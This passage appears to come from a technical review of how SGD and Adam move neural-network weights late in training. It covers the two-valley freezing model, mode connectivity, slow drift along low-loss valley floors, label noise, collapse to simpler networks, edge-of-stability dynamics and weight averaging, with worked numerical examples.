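This measure is called the Jaccard similarity. Two copies that each make 100 mistakes and share 80 of them have a similarity of 80/120, or about 0.67, and two copies with identical mistakes have a similarity of 1. Comparing weights would be less reliable because it is sensitive to the order of the hidden units. Yang and colleagues defined the freezing time as the earliest time after which all later copies have a similarity above a set threshold. The definition was robust to the choice of threshold and correlated strongly with other criteria based on predictions and on training loss.

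The definition relies on predictions, and two networks in different valleys could make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues did find separate valleys in this task. Independent SGD runs from the same initial weights ended in distinct clusters, with loss barriers between them.

They then varied the noise by using learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs from the same initial weights for each combination. To compare runs with different learning rates, they multiplied the freezing time by the learning rate. This adjusted freezing time increased with the noise strength η/B. Stronger noise also left the final networks more spread out in weight space and, on average, in flatter valleys. If volume alone decided the outcome, the learning rate and batch size should not have made this much difference.

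A run with strong noise can search for longer before freezing without needing more passes through the data, because a small batch size gives more updates per epoch and a high learning rate makes each update larger.

#### The two-valley model

Yang and colleagues explained these results with a landscape of two dimensions:

L(x, y) = L₀(y) + x(x − g₁(y))/f₁(y) for x ≥ 0

L(x, y) = L₀(y) + x(x + g₂(y))/f₂(y) for x < 0

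The coordinate y measures the progress of training, and x is the position across two valleys. The right valley has its minimum at x = g₁/2 and curvature 2/f₁, and the left valley has its minimum at x = −g₂/2 and curvature 2/f₂. The ratio γ = f₁/f₂ is greater than 1, so the right valley is flatter. The valleys are equally deep, which isolates the effect of flatness. As y grows, the valleys move apart and become flatter, and the barrier between them rises.

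The noise in the model is proportional to the Hessian, so it is weaker in the flatter valley. Weights in the sharper valley receive larger kicks and escape more often. While hopping is still frequent, the probability of being in the flatter valley is about

P_flat ≈ 1 / (1 + γ^(−1/2) · exp[−ΔL (f₁ − f₂) / 2Δ])

where ΔL is the height of the barrier and Δ is the noise strength, which grows with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. With equally strong noise in both valleys, Yang and colleagues calculate a probability of γ/(1 + γ), or two thirds if one valley is twice as flat as the other. The Hessian-shaped noise always gives a higher probability than this.

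The formula seems to contradict the experiments, because a larger Δ makes the run less likely to be in the flatter valley at any given stage of training. The explanation is that stronger noise also keeps the run hopping until a later stage, when ΔL(f₁ − f₂) is larger and the preference for the flatter valley is stronger. Hopping freezes when escapes become too slow to keep up with the changing landscape. Putting the freezing point into the formula gives

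P_flat ≈ 1 / (1 + γ^(−1/2) · (√Δ / c)^(1 − γ))

where c is approximately constant. The exponent 1 − γ is negative, so stronger noise now raises the probability of ending in the flatter valley. For example, take γ = 2 and a run that ends in the flatter valley 80% of the time. Noise four times as strong raises this to about 89%. In simulations with 2,000 runs for each setting, the adjusted freezing time and the probability of ending in the flatter valley both rose with the learning rate and the noise strength.

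The model assumes that valleys become flatter and barriers higher as training proceeds. These conditions are enough to produce hopping and freezing, but some networks may not meet them. The model also assumes that both valleys are stable, so its bias toward flat valleys comes from noise. A high learning rate can also make sharp valleys unstable, which is another reason SGD avoids them.

#### Search before the slow phase

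These results change the order of events in the two-phase picture, because much of the useful search came before the run settled in a basin. The slow phase would start only after this search. Yang and colleagues suggest treating learning rate and batch size schedules as ways to control when a run settles. A high learning rate early on would matter because it leaves the final basin undecided for longer.

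The small task limits how far this conclusion generalizes. The main network was a fully connected network on MNIST, where test accuracy varied only weakly across the grid of settings. Yang and colleagues report that stronger noise improved the best test accuracy among the 20 repeats. This is weaker evidence than a higher average would be, because the best of 20 results tends to rise whenever the results vary more, even if the average stays the same. They also ran experiments with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but the detailed grid is for MNIST.

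The volume and noise explanations can both be partly right. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and random sampling mostly give the same predictions on easy tasks, while Yang and colleagues found that noise changes the flatness of the final valley on a task where predictions hardly differ. Architecture and volume may therefore determine most of what a network predicts, and SGD noise may influence which of many similar solutions it reaches.

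### Curved paths between trained networks

In the two-valley model, a run stays in its valley because the barrier becomes too high to cross. Real networks have many more dimensions, and a path around the barrier may exist, like the path that connects solutions on the same branch of the curve ab = 1.

In 2018, two groups reported low-loss paths between trained networks. Garipov and colleagues joined two networks with a smooth curve. Draxler and colleagues developed AutoNEB, which starts from the straight line between two networks and bends it step by step until the loss is low all the way along. Later researchers often cited these results as evidence that separate solutions belong to one large connected valley.

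The original evidence was weaker than it seemed. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, found that the training script released by Garipov and colleagues used the same random seed for every run unless the user changed it, so two default runs started from the same weights and finished close together. Tian and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the networks' weights in each layer, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was between 0.45 and 0.98 for two networks from the default script, and below 0.08 for networks with different seeds. When they applied the curve method to two networks with different seeds, the training loss on the path rose above 1.15, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network on this task.

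AutoNEB was also unreliable in their tests. In four runs on ResNet-20 with the standard settings, the highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.52 to 1.65, compared with about 0.01 for a well-trained network.

Tian and colleagues then developed a method that did connect independent networks. It moves one network a small step towards the other, rescales each layer's weights to keep their variance constant, and trains briefly to bring the loss back down. It repeats these steps until the first network reaches the second, increasing the number of layers it moves in stages. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the training loss stayed below 0.04 along the whole path, and below 0.006 after further tuning. The method gave consistent results over at least ten pairs of networks and worked on newer architectures, including a small transformer for images. Finding one ResNet-18 path took 21 hours on a high-end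 graphics processor.

The training loss was low along the ResNet-18 path, but the test loss rose between the two networks.

Similar paths exist between language models. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trained GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights on five text datasets. They aligned each pair of models to remove differences that do not affect predictions, such as the order of hidden units. A straight line between the aligned models still had a barrier of 0.18 to 0.45 in validation loss, the loss on text held out from training. Adding one trainable bend to the line lowered the barrier to between 0.01 and 0.06.

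Whether solutions are connected can also depend on the network's width. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in wide enough two-layer networks, the solutions that satisfy a given optimizer's constraints on the weights form one connected set. They also constructed a narrow network in which the solutions favored by AdamW and those favored by Muon lie in separate regions, and every path between the regions reaches a loss of at least ½.

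### Rising curvature keeps the weights in place

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, use changes in curvature to explain why SGD does not drift along the low-loss paths that join separate solutions. When the walls of a valley become steeper along its floor, random movement against the walls pushes the weights back to where the valley is wider. They call this an entropic force, a term from physics for a force that comes from random motion instead of from a slope. A path with no loss barrier can therefore still be very hard for SGD to follow.

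To test this, they trained Wide ResNet-16-4 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Each network trained for 200 epochs with momentum, an initial learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images. They then used AutoNEB to construct paths between pairs of networks:

1. Place several intermediate networks, called pivots, on the straight line between the two trained networks.
2. Treat neighboring pivots as if springs joined them, and train the pivots to lower their loss in directions perpendicular to the path.
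3. Add new pivots wherever the loss between two existing ones is above a threshold.
4. Repeat with smaller learning rates, from 0.1 down to 0.001.

Unlike the ResNet-20 paths that Tian and colleagues found with the same method, these paths had no loss barriers. The loss was often lower in the middle of a path than at its ends. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that the springs between pivots reduce the effect of noise and let the pivots reach lower loss.

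To measure curvature along the paths, they estimated the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues and, using 1,024 training images, a large part of its spectrum. The largest eigenvalue and the sum rose sharply away from the trained networks, and the whole estimated spectrum shifted upwards. The lower loss in the middle does not seem to explain this, because the loss fell between the first and second pivots and then stayed almost constant while the curvature kept rising.

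Curvature can change while the predictions stay the same, which is a known weakness of using it as a measure. This matters less for explaining how SGD moves, because the movement depends on the actual curvature at the current weights.

#### SGD restricted to a path

Di Carlo and colleagues next tested whether the rise in curvature pushes the weights. Ordinary SGD quickly leaves the path in one of the many other directions, so after every 15 normal SGD steps they moved the weights back to the nearest point on the path. Returning after every step would have removed the effect, which takes several noisy steps to build up.

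Runs that started partway along a path drifted back to the nearest end, even though the loss was slightly higher there. Runs that started farther in took longer to return. The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as one would expect if SGD noise causes it. In one test, the return time grew roughly exponentially with batch size. Adam and SGD with momentum responded more strongly to the curvature than plain SGD did.

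This is good evidence that noise and curvature together create a force along the path. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where the weights are free to leave the path in many directions. Di Carlo and colleagues also point out that the barriers are statistical, meaning that noise can still carry a run across one, but this is extremely unlikely.

Many low-loss paths connect any two networks, and AutoNEB finds only some of them, so it might have missed a path along which curvature doesn't rise. To check for this bias, Di Carlo and colleagues also looked at straight lines between networks that had shared the first part of their training, and found a similar rise in curvature.

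#### Barriers that outlast loss barriers

Di Carlo and colleagues used the instability analysis of Frankle and colleagues. They copied a ResNet-20 at epoch k of its training on CIFAR-10, trained the copies to the end, and measured the loss and the largest Hessian eigenvalue along the straight lines between them. They measured the barrier by dividing the highest value on each line by the lowest.

For small k, this ratio was larger for the loss than for curvature. As k increased, the loss barrier fell quickly while the rise in curvature persisted longer, so for large k the ratio was larger for curvature. The same pattern appeared with ResNet-20 and the much deeper ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. Two networks can therefore pass the usual test for lying in the same basin and still have a region of higher curvature between them.

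Di Carlo and colleagues take this as support for a two-phase picture in which the slope of the loss first brings the weights into a basin, and the forces created by noise matter more later. But the ratios do not measure the strength of either force, so we cannot tell from them when one overtakes the other. The experiments also do not show that a run ever needs to cross these regions to find a better solution. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that curvature may keep runs away from connected solutions that overfit the training data, but leave this for future work. This would explain why long training often does little harm.

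## What moves the weights once the loss is low?

On a valley floor the average gradient is zero, so descent no longer explains why the weights move. They keep moving because SGD noise knocks them a little way up the valley walls, and because a large learning rate can make them bounce between the walls even without noise. Either kind of sideways movement can also push the weights along the floor, often towards places where the walls are less steep.

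### A valley with two weights

The smallest useful example has two weights, x and y, and the loss

L(x, y) = ½(1 + y²)x²

The loss is zero wherever x = 0, so the valley floor is the whole y-axis. The curvature across the valley is 1 + y², so the valley is flattest at y = 0. The slope of the loss is (1 + y²)x in the x direction and yx² in the y direction.

Suppose that SGD noise adds a random error with standard deviation 1 to the x-slope and leaves the y-slope alone. With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and a start at y = 2, two things happen at very different speeds:

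1. **x settles.** Each step multiplies x by 1 − η(1 + y²) = 0.95 and adds a random kick of about 0.01. The starting value of x fades over about 20 steps. From then on, the pull towards the floor balances the kicks, and the average of x² is about η/(2(1 + y²)), or 0.001.
2. **y drifts.** The kicks push x to the left as often as to the right, but the y-slope depends on x², which is never negative. The effect of the kicks on y therefore doesn't cancel, and every step moves y slightly towards 0.

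Multiplying the average y-slope by the learning rate gives the drift:

average change in y per step ≈ −(η²/2) · y/(1 + y²)

At y = 2, y drifts by 0.00002 per step. Drifting from y = 2 to y = 1 takes (2/η²)(ln 2 + 3/2) ≈ 4.39/η² steps, or about 44,000. Halving η doubles the time x needs to settle, to about 40 steps, and quadruples the time y needs to drift the same distance, to about 175,000 steps.

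The loss curve would not show any of this. The average loss, ½(1 + y²) times the average of x², is η/4, or 0.0025, everywhere on the floor. It stays at that value for all 44,000 steps while the curvature falls from 5 to 2.

Batch size matters too. The drift is proportional to the variance of the noise, so the number of steps grows in proportion to B/η².

If the noise also acts along y with standard deviation 1, each step adds a random kick of about 0.01 to y. Over 44,000 steps, these kicks add up to a typical displacement of about 2.1, twice the distance that y drifted in the first version. A smaller learning rate doesn't change this, because the drift then takes more steps, which offsets the smaller kicks. y now follows a random walk biased towards the flat part of the valley. In the long run, the weights spend about 45% as much time near y = 2 as near y = 0.

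Di Carlo and colleagues use a general version of this model, with loss ½g(y)x² and noise in both directions, to explain the force they measured along paths between trained networks. Their averaged equation omits the factor ½ from the loss, which makes the force twice as strong as the model implies but doesn't change its direction. With the factor restored, the time spent at a point is proportional to 1/√g instead of 1/g, so where the valley is four times as steep, a run spends half as much time instead of a quarter.

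### The two time scales

Li, Wang and Arora (2021) proved in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* that the same separation of timescales holds for a broad class of losses. When the learning rate η is small, SGD follows the gradient to the valley floor in about 1/η steps, then moves along the floor over about 1/η² steps.

To describe the slow movement, they measure time as t = (number of steps) × η². As η shrinks to zero, the distribution of SGD's position after T/η² steps approaches that of a random process Y at time T. The process begins at the point on the floor that noise-free descent would reach, and it obeys

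dY = Σ∥^½ dW − ½ H⁺K[Σ∥] dt − P K[H⁺Σ⊥∥] dt − ½ P K[S] dt

Here H is the Hessian, H⁺ is its inverse in the directions across the valley, and P keeps only the part of a movement that points along the floor. For a matrix M, the vector K[M] gives the rate at which the curvature, weighted by M, changes with each weight. The noise covariance Σ has a part along the floor (Σ∥), a part across it (Σ⊥) and a part for the correlation between the two (Σ⊥∥). The matrix S solves HS + SH = Σ⊥, and ηS is the covariance of the weights' jitter across the valley. In order, the four terms are:

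- a random walk, caused by noise that points along the floor;
- a correction that keeps this random walk on the floor where the floor bends;
- a drift that occurs if the noise along the floor is correlated with the noise across it;
- a drift caused by jitter across the valley, in places where the steepness of the walls changes along the floor.

In the first version of the two-weight valley, S = 1/(2(1 + y²)) and only the last term is non-zero. That term equals −½ · y/(1 + y²) per unit of t, which matches the drift worked out above.

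Li and colleagues credit the mechanism to Blanc and colleagues (2020), whose analysis covered only about η^(−1.6) steps. The total movement over that many steps is of order η^0.4, which vanishes as η shrinks, whereas the movement over 1/η² steps does not.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The loss has three continuous derivatives, and the floor is a smooth surface.
- The loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves the floor.
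- Noise-free descent from the starting point ends on the floor, and the process Y never leaves the region where this is true.
- The loss and the noise at each point stay fixed while η goes to zero.

Because of the last assumption, the theorem doesn't specify how small the learning rate must be in practice. At η = 0.1, a common value for image classifiers, 1/η is 10 and 1/η² is 100, so the two periods could easily overlap. When the learning rate is small, a run moving on the 1/η² scale stays in its basin, because escaping to another generally takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/η. The theorem is therefore good support for the claim that weights can keep moving in a settled run, at least if the noise does not vanish.

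### Label noise

The equation becomes much simpler for label noise, which means adding a fresh random error of +δ or −δ to the target each time SGD uses an example. For a network that fits its data exactly and trains on squared error, the noise covariance on the floor is then δ²H. The noise is strongest in the steepest directions and is zero along the floor, so the random walk disappears. What remains is

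dY = −(δ²/4) · P∇tr(H) dt

where tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of its eigenvalues. The weights slide steadily along the floor towards lower total curvature.

In the two-weight valley with δ = 1, label noise gives the x-slope an error with variance 1 + y² instead of 1. The noise is stronger where the valley is steeper, and y now drifts from 2 to 1 in only about 13,900 steps. During the drift, the average loss measured against the true targets falls from 0.0125 to 0.005.

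Label noise also explains the drift that Arditi and colleagues saw along the curve ab = 1. Their targets contain random errors, and the total curvature on the curve is proportional to a² + b², which is smallest at the two points where their runs ended.

Li and colleagues worked out the consequences for a regression problem with d input features, of which only κ matter. Their model gives feature j the coefficient u_j² − v_j², and the total curvature on the floor is a weighted sum of all the u_j² and v_j². Moving towards lower curvature therefore shrinks unneeded coefficients to zero. SGD with label noise needs a number of examples proportional to κ ln d to find the true coefficients, whereas gradient descent from large initial weights needs a number proportional to d. For 10 relevant features out of 10,000, κ ln d is about 92. Lower curvature helps here because of how the model represents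 its coefficients, so it may not help in other models.

### Drift in other directions

Noise does not always lower curvature. Li and colleagues constructed a loss with a circular valley floor and noise in at least three directions across it. The noise varies around the circle so that the drift always points anticlockwise, as in a three-phase electric motor. The weights circle the floor at a constant speed forever. Because they keep returning to the same points, no quantity can fall steadily along their path, so this drift doesn't minimize any measure of curvature.

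Networks with two layers offer a simple way to predict the direction. Let W be the weights of the later layer and U those of the earlier one, in a network without activation functions. Following the gradient in infinitely small steps never changes the difference between their squared sizes, ‖W‖² − ‖U‖². A real SGD step changes it by

η² (‖g_W‖² − ‖g_U‖²)

where g_W and g_U are the batch gradients of the two layers. Noise therefore enlarges whichever layer has the larger gradients, relative to the other.

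Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed a case in which this effect balances the layers in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*. Their network is very wide and starts with large weights in the first layer and small weights in the second. The second layer then has the larger gradients, so label noise makes its weights oscillate and the first layer's weights shrink. At first the network behaves like a linear model whose weights hardly move from their starting values. The shrinking ends this period after a number of steps proportional to 1/(σ²η²), where σ is the size of the label noise. The first-layer weights then line up with the true solution. The proof requires an extremely small learning rate, but the scaling with η matches the general theorem's prediction.

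Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders*, found the opposite outcome. Their autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, has two linear layers, an encoder U and a decoder W. The middle layer between them is too narrow to carry all the information, so some error always remains. At every best solution, the encoder's gradient is exactly zero on every batch, but the decoder's is not. The decoder's gradient is also at right angles to its weights, so each noisy step lengthens the weights, just as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than either of the other sides.

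The decoder grows over about B/η² steps, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grows with it. Both stop growing when this eigenvalue reaches about 2/η, beyond which steps of size η become unstable. In simulations, the final size of the weights matched this prediction. The network's output hardly changes during this drift, so the largest eigenvalue can rise to its limit without any new learning. The total curvature, however, first falls and then rises if all directions in the decoder grow together from a balanced start. Whether SGD moves towards flatter solutions can thus depend on the measure of flatness as well as on the task.

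### Does SGD spread evenly over the valley floor?

In Millidge's version of the two-phase picture, the weights diffuse uniformly across the set of solutions. The equation of Li and colleagues makes it possible to check what this would require. Suppose that the noise is equally strong in every direction everywhere. The first two terms then describe a random walk that would eventually cover a floor of finite size evenly. The last term adds a drift towards places where the product of the non-zero eigenvalues, λ₁ · … · λ_M, is small. In the long run, the time spent around a point is proportional to

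1/√(λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λ_M)

This is the formula for the volume of a valley's cross-section. (For this special case, Li and colleagues give a drift twice as large as their general equation implies. The formula here follows the general equation.) Under these conditions, SGD would spread evenly over the volume of the low-loss region instead of over its floor, so it would spend more time in flat stretches. This is close to what Millidge describes, but real SGD noise does not meet the conditions.

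The noise in SGD depends on the weights. For squared error, the gradient of one example is its prediction error times the gradient of the prediction. If the network fits every example exactly, the gradient of every batch is therefore zero, and SGD can never leave that point, as Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) note in *Stochastic Collapse*. SGD keeps moving along the bottom of the basin only if some noise remains, for example because of label noise or because the network cannot fit the data exactly. Noise that shrinks as the fit improves may partly explain why the low-learning-rate runs of Das and colleagues still depended on their initial weights after 5,000 epochs.

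SGD noise also cannot push the weights in most directions, because it is a combination of the gradients of single examples. With n training examples, the noise has at most n − 1 independent directions. If a network with a million weights fits 10,000 examples exactly, the noise at any given point can push the weights along fewer than 10,000 of the floor's 990,000 or so directions. Randomly altering the training images increases the number of distinct examples, but an even random walk would still need equal noise in all of the floor's directions.

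Finally, SGD can get stuck where the loss is very flat. For example, a model might multiply its input by Q(u, v) and be trained on random targets unrelated to the input. The best value of Q is then 0, and each example's gradient is proportional to ∇Q.

- If Q = u(u² + v²), the floor is the line u = 0, and on it ∇Q = (v², 0). The noise keeps kicking u to either side. As in the two-weight valley, these kicks move v towards 0, the flattest point on the line.
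- If Q = u²(u² + v²), the floor is the same line, but ∇Q is zero everywhere on it. Every example has a gradient of exactly zero, although the model fits none of them. A run that arrives on the line stays where it is, however far that is from the flattest point.

The second model violates the assumption that the loss curves upwards in every direction away from the floor. A flatter loss around the floor can therefore mean less movement along it.

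### Normalization and weight decay

Most modern networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the activity inside the network. The output may then depend only on the direction of the weight vector and not on its length. In that case, multiplying all the weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but a step of a given size turns the vector less. Weight decay steadily shortens the vector, while noisy steps lengthen it.

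Li, Wang and Yu (2022), in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*, used this to prove that the slow phase can be much shorter than earlier bounds suggested. If the weight decay factor is λ, the length of the vector settles at a value proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4). The effective learning rate, η divided by the squared length, is then about √(ηλ). Putting this rate into the 1/η² rule gives a slow time scale of about 1/(ηλ) steps. For η = 0.8 and λ = 0.0005, which they used in one CIFAR-10 experiment, this is 2,500 steps, before constant and logarithmic factors. Without weight decay, the vector would keep getting longer and the effective learning rate would keep falling, so the weights would go through the same states exponentially more slowly.

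They also proved that runs from every starting point near the floor approach the same final distribution. This is the closest thing to a proof that the long-run distribution of the slow phase doesn't depend on where it began. The theorem assumes that the floor is connected and that the noise acts in every direction along it, but a fixed training set cannot supply such noise to a network with many more weights than examples. The theorem also doesn't show that the final distribution is even.

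With several separate basins, the starting point matters for far longer. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Three-stage Evolution and Fast Equilibrium for SGD with Non-degerate Critical Points*, studied normalized networks under the assumptions that the noise is equally strong in every direction and that all minima are isolated points. They found three stages:

| Stage | What happens | Number of steps, up to constants |
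|---|---|---|
| Descent | The run reaches the bottom of the nearest basin | 1/√(ηλ) |
| Diffusion | The run spreads out within that basin | 1/(ηλ) |
| Tunneling | The run moves between basins | exponential in 1/√(ηλ) |

For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, and with all constants equal to 1, the stages would take about 140 steps, 20,000 steps and e^141 steps. No real run would reach the third stage. After the second stage, the share of runs in each basin is still almost the same as at the start. The assumption of isolated minima does not fit overparameterized networks, so this result and Li, Wang and Yu's describe two simplified extremes. In a landscape with several disconnected floors, a run's position would probably stop depending on where it started on its floor long before the run could reach another floor.

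### Collapse towards simpler networks

SGD noise can also switch off parts of a network. Chen and colleagues studied invariant sets, which are sets of weights that SGD cannot leave once it has entered them, whatever batches it draws. Two kinds are common in neural networks:

- **Vanishing units.** If all the weights into and out of a hidden unit are zero, and the unit's activation function outputs zero for zero input, then every example gives these weights a gradient of zero. The unit stays off.
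- **Identical units.** If two units in the same layer have the same incoming and outgoing weights, they always receive the same gradient. They remain copies of each other.

In either case, the network behaves like a smaller one. A network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units has 2,048 sets of the first kind and more than a million of the second.

Noise draws SGD towards these sets because it becomes weaker near them. Close to an invariant set, the random part of a step is proportional to the distance to the set, so each step multiplies that distance by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.6 or 0.5 with equal chance. A typical run gets closer over many steps, because one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, even though the average factor is 1.05.

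For a single weight θ with an invariant set at θ = 0, Chen and colleagues proved that SGD, approximated as a continuous process, is drawn to zero if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

Here L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero, and D is η/(2B) times the variance of the single-example gradients. The noise term is never negative, and if it is large enough, it outweighs a negative curvature and SGD settles at a local maximum of the loss. Collapse can therefore raise the training loss, unlike a drift along the valley floor.

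Suppose a unit has one weight in and one weight out, and its activation function has slope 1 at zero. Under label noise with variance ζ² and learning rate η, the unit collapses if ηζ²/2 is greater than the absolute slope of the best straight-line fit to the data. The noise therefore removes units whose signal is weak compared with it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, the unit collapses if the absolute slope is below 0.05.

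Chen and colleagues then looked for collapse in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They counted a unit as vanished if its weights were below 10% of the largest in its layer, and two units as identical if their weights differed by less than 10%. After training, many layers contained large groups of nearly identical units. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units, as the theory predicts. Batch size had an irregular effect, which is harder to explain because the theory depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

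Another experiment gives direct evidence that the weights can keep changing in a consistent direction after the loss levels off. At a learning rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000, but the longer the researchers continued training at this rate, the fewer independent units remained.

### Movement without noise

Full-batch gradient descent can also lower curvature. In a valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the floor by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot the floor by more each time.

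In the two-weight valley with η = 0.5, the limit 2/η is 4. Suppose a run without noise starts at x = 0.1 and y = 2, where the curvature is 5. The first step multiplies x by −1.5. After five steps x is about −0.5, and the slope yx² has pulled y down to about 1.66, where the curvature is 3.7. This is below the limit, so the oscillation dies away. After ten steps the weights are almost at rest near y = 1.27, with a curvature of 2.6. The push along y depends on x², so it is the same whether random kicks or overshooting made x large.

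As Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth recount, Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that a neural network's largest Hessian eigenvalue rises during full-batch training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays close to that value. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. Oscillations repeatedly build up, push the curvature back down and fade, after which the curvature rises again.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes the path that remains after averaging over these oscillations. Gradient descent lowers the curvature in short bursts. The central flow, a smooth curve through weight space, replaces these bursts with a steady force of the same average strength. It follows the gradient while staying inside the region where steps of size η are stable. The argument behind the flow was heuristic, but in the experiments gradient descent stayed close to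 this curve over long stretches of training. For losses of the form g + εh, *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) later derived the central flow as the formal limit of gradient descent as ε goes to zero. Because the limit is formal, the derivation is systematic but not a full proof.

Noise drift can lower curvature at any level, slowly and at a rate that depends on batch size. Overshooting at the edge of stability lowers curvature within a few steps, but only once it reaches about 2/η. The theorem of Li and colleagues excludes overshooting because 2/η goes to infinity as η goes to zero. Ordinary training uses small batches and large learning rates, so both effects can be present, and a fall in curvature late in a run does not show that SGD noise caused it. Varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate is a better test, and in the path experiments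 of Di Carlo and colleagues the results suggested that noise was the cause.

### The drift of Adam

Most large networks train with Adam or a relative of it instead of plain SGD. Adam divides the step for each weight by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* extends the equation for the slow phase to Adam and finds the same two time scales, about 1/η steps to reach the floor and about 1/η² steps along it. The direction of the drift is different. With label noise, SGD lowers the sum of the diagonal entries of the Hessian, H₁₁ + H₂₂ + …, whereas Adam lowers the sum of their square roots:

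√H₁₁ + √H₂₂ + …

The square roots come from Adam's rescaling. Under label noise, the average squared gradient of weight i is proportional to Hᵢᵢ, so Adam divides that weight's steps by roughly √Hᵢᵢ. The weight's contribution then changes from Hᵢᵢ to Hᵢᵢ/√Hᵢᵢ = √Hᵢᵢ.

This changes which solutions training drifts towards in the slow phase. If one solution has diagonal entries 4 and 0 and another has 2 and 2, both sums are 4, so SGD does not drift towards either. The sums of square roots are 2 and about 2.83, so Adam drifts towards the first solution, where the curvature is concentrated in one weight. In regression problems with few relevant features, with the same kind of model that Li and colleagues studied, Adam therefore needed less data than SGD to find the true coefficients.

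Adam's advantage over SGD depends on the problem. In deep matrix factorization, where a product of several matrices has to match a low-rank target, Adam did no better than SGD, probably because a low sum of square roots does not favour low rank.

Noise seems essential to Adam's drift. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* contrasts its result with work by Cattaneo and colleagues (2024), who studied Adam on the full dataset over a shorter period. They found that without noise, Adam tends to raise curvature if its average of squared gradients has a longer memory than its average of gradients, as it does in the usual settings. SGD obeys the same slow equation with or without momentum, so momentum alone does not change the direction of the slow drift.

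## Does the slow phase find better solutions?

The weights can keep moving at low loss without improving the network. In Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's autoencoder, the weights drifted for a long time while the output hardly changed. To find out whether late movement helps, researchers have to compare the network's performance on new data at different points in training. Most of the evidence comes from averaging weights from late in a run, keeping the learning rate high for longer than it takes to fit the data, and studying grokking on small tasks.

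### Averaging the weights of a late run

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, introduced a procedure called stochastic weight averaging:

1. Train a network in the usual way for about 75% of the normal number of epochs.
2. Continue with a constant learning rate, or with one that repeatedly falls and jumps back up.
3. Save the weights after every epoch, or at the lowest point of each learning rate cycle.
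4. Take the plain average of all the saved weights.
5. Pass through the training data once more to recompute the statistics that batch normalization layers need.

Averaging the weights of the saved networks produces a single network. The average of two networks lies halfway along the straight line between them, so if a barrier separated the saved networks, their average would probably perform badly. Averaging works, which is evidence that a run stays in one basin late in training.

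Averaging the weights of several checkpoints can give a network with lower loss than any of them. Suppose that the loss near the bottom of a basin rises equally steeply in all directions, and that SGD noise scatters each weight around its best value with a standard deviation of 0.01. In a network with a million weights, every checkpoint is about 10 units from the centre. Longer training almost never brings the run much closer, because a million independent errors would all have to be small at once. Averaging ten independent checkpoints reduces the distance to about 3.2 and the loss above the minimum to a tenth.

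This effect can be large. Izmailov and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05. The individual checkpoints stayed at about 65% test accuracy, but the average of all checkpoints from epoch 140 on reached 81.7%.

Ordinary training lowers the learning rate towards the end, which also removes most of the noise, so it is a much stronger baseline. The table compares their test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

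| Network | Dataset | Ordinary SGD | Averaging, same number of epochs | Averaging, 50% more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 72.55% | 73.91% | 74.27% |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 78.49% | 79.77% | 80.35% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 80.82% | 81.46% | 82.15% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.25% | 93.59% | 93.64% |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-10 | 95.28% | 95.56% | 95.83% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 96.18% | 96.45% | 96.79% |

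On ImageNet, ten epochs of averaging raised the accuracy of three pretrained networks by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. This comparison is less even because the averaged networks trained for ten more epochs.

Noise removal alone does not explain why the average did better than ordinary SGD on test data, since ordinary SGD often had a slightly lower final training loss. Izmailov and colleagues argue that the low-loss region for test data has a similar shape to the one for training data but is slightly shifted, so a point near the edge of the training region can lie outside the test region. On the line between the two solutions, the ordinary SGD solution was near such an edge, with the training loss rising steeply on one side, while the average was in a flatter, more central place. Training loss and test error also rose more slowly around the average along ten random directions.

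This is good evidence that a basin contains better points than the ones SGD visits. It is weaker evidence for the two-phase picture, because the moving weights did not improve during the run. In the constant-rate experiment, the gain came from cancelling out their movement.

Later work also suggests that averaging has mostly the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested averaging on seven tasks, including image classification, translation and speech recognition, using NadamW, a relative of Adam, with a learning rate that fell to zero. Averaged weights reached a preset target score in a mean of 78% of the usual number of steps. Final scores improved only slightly, and only translation showed a notable gain.

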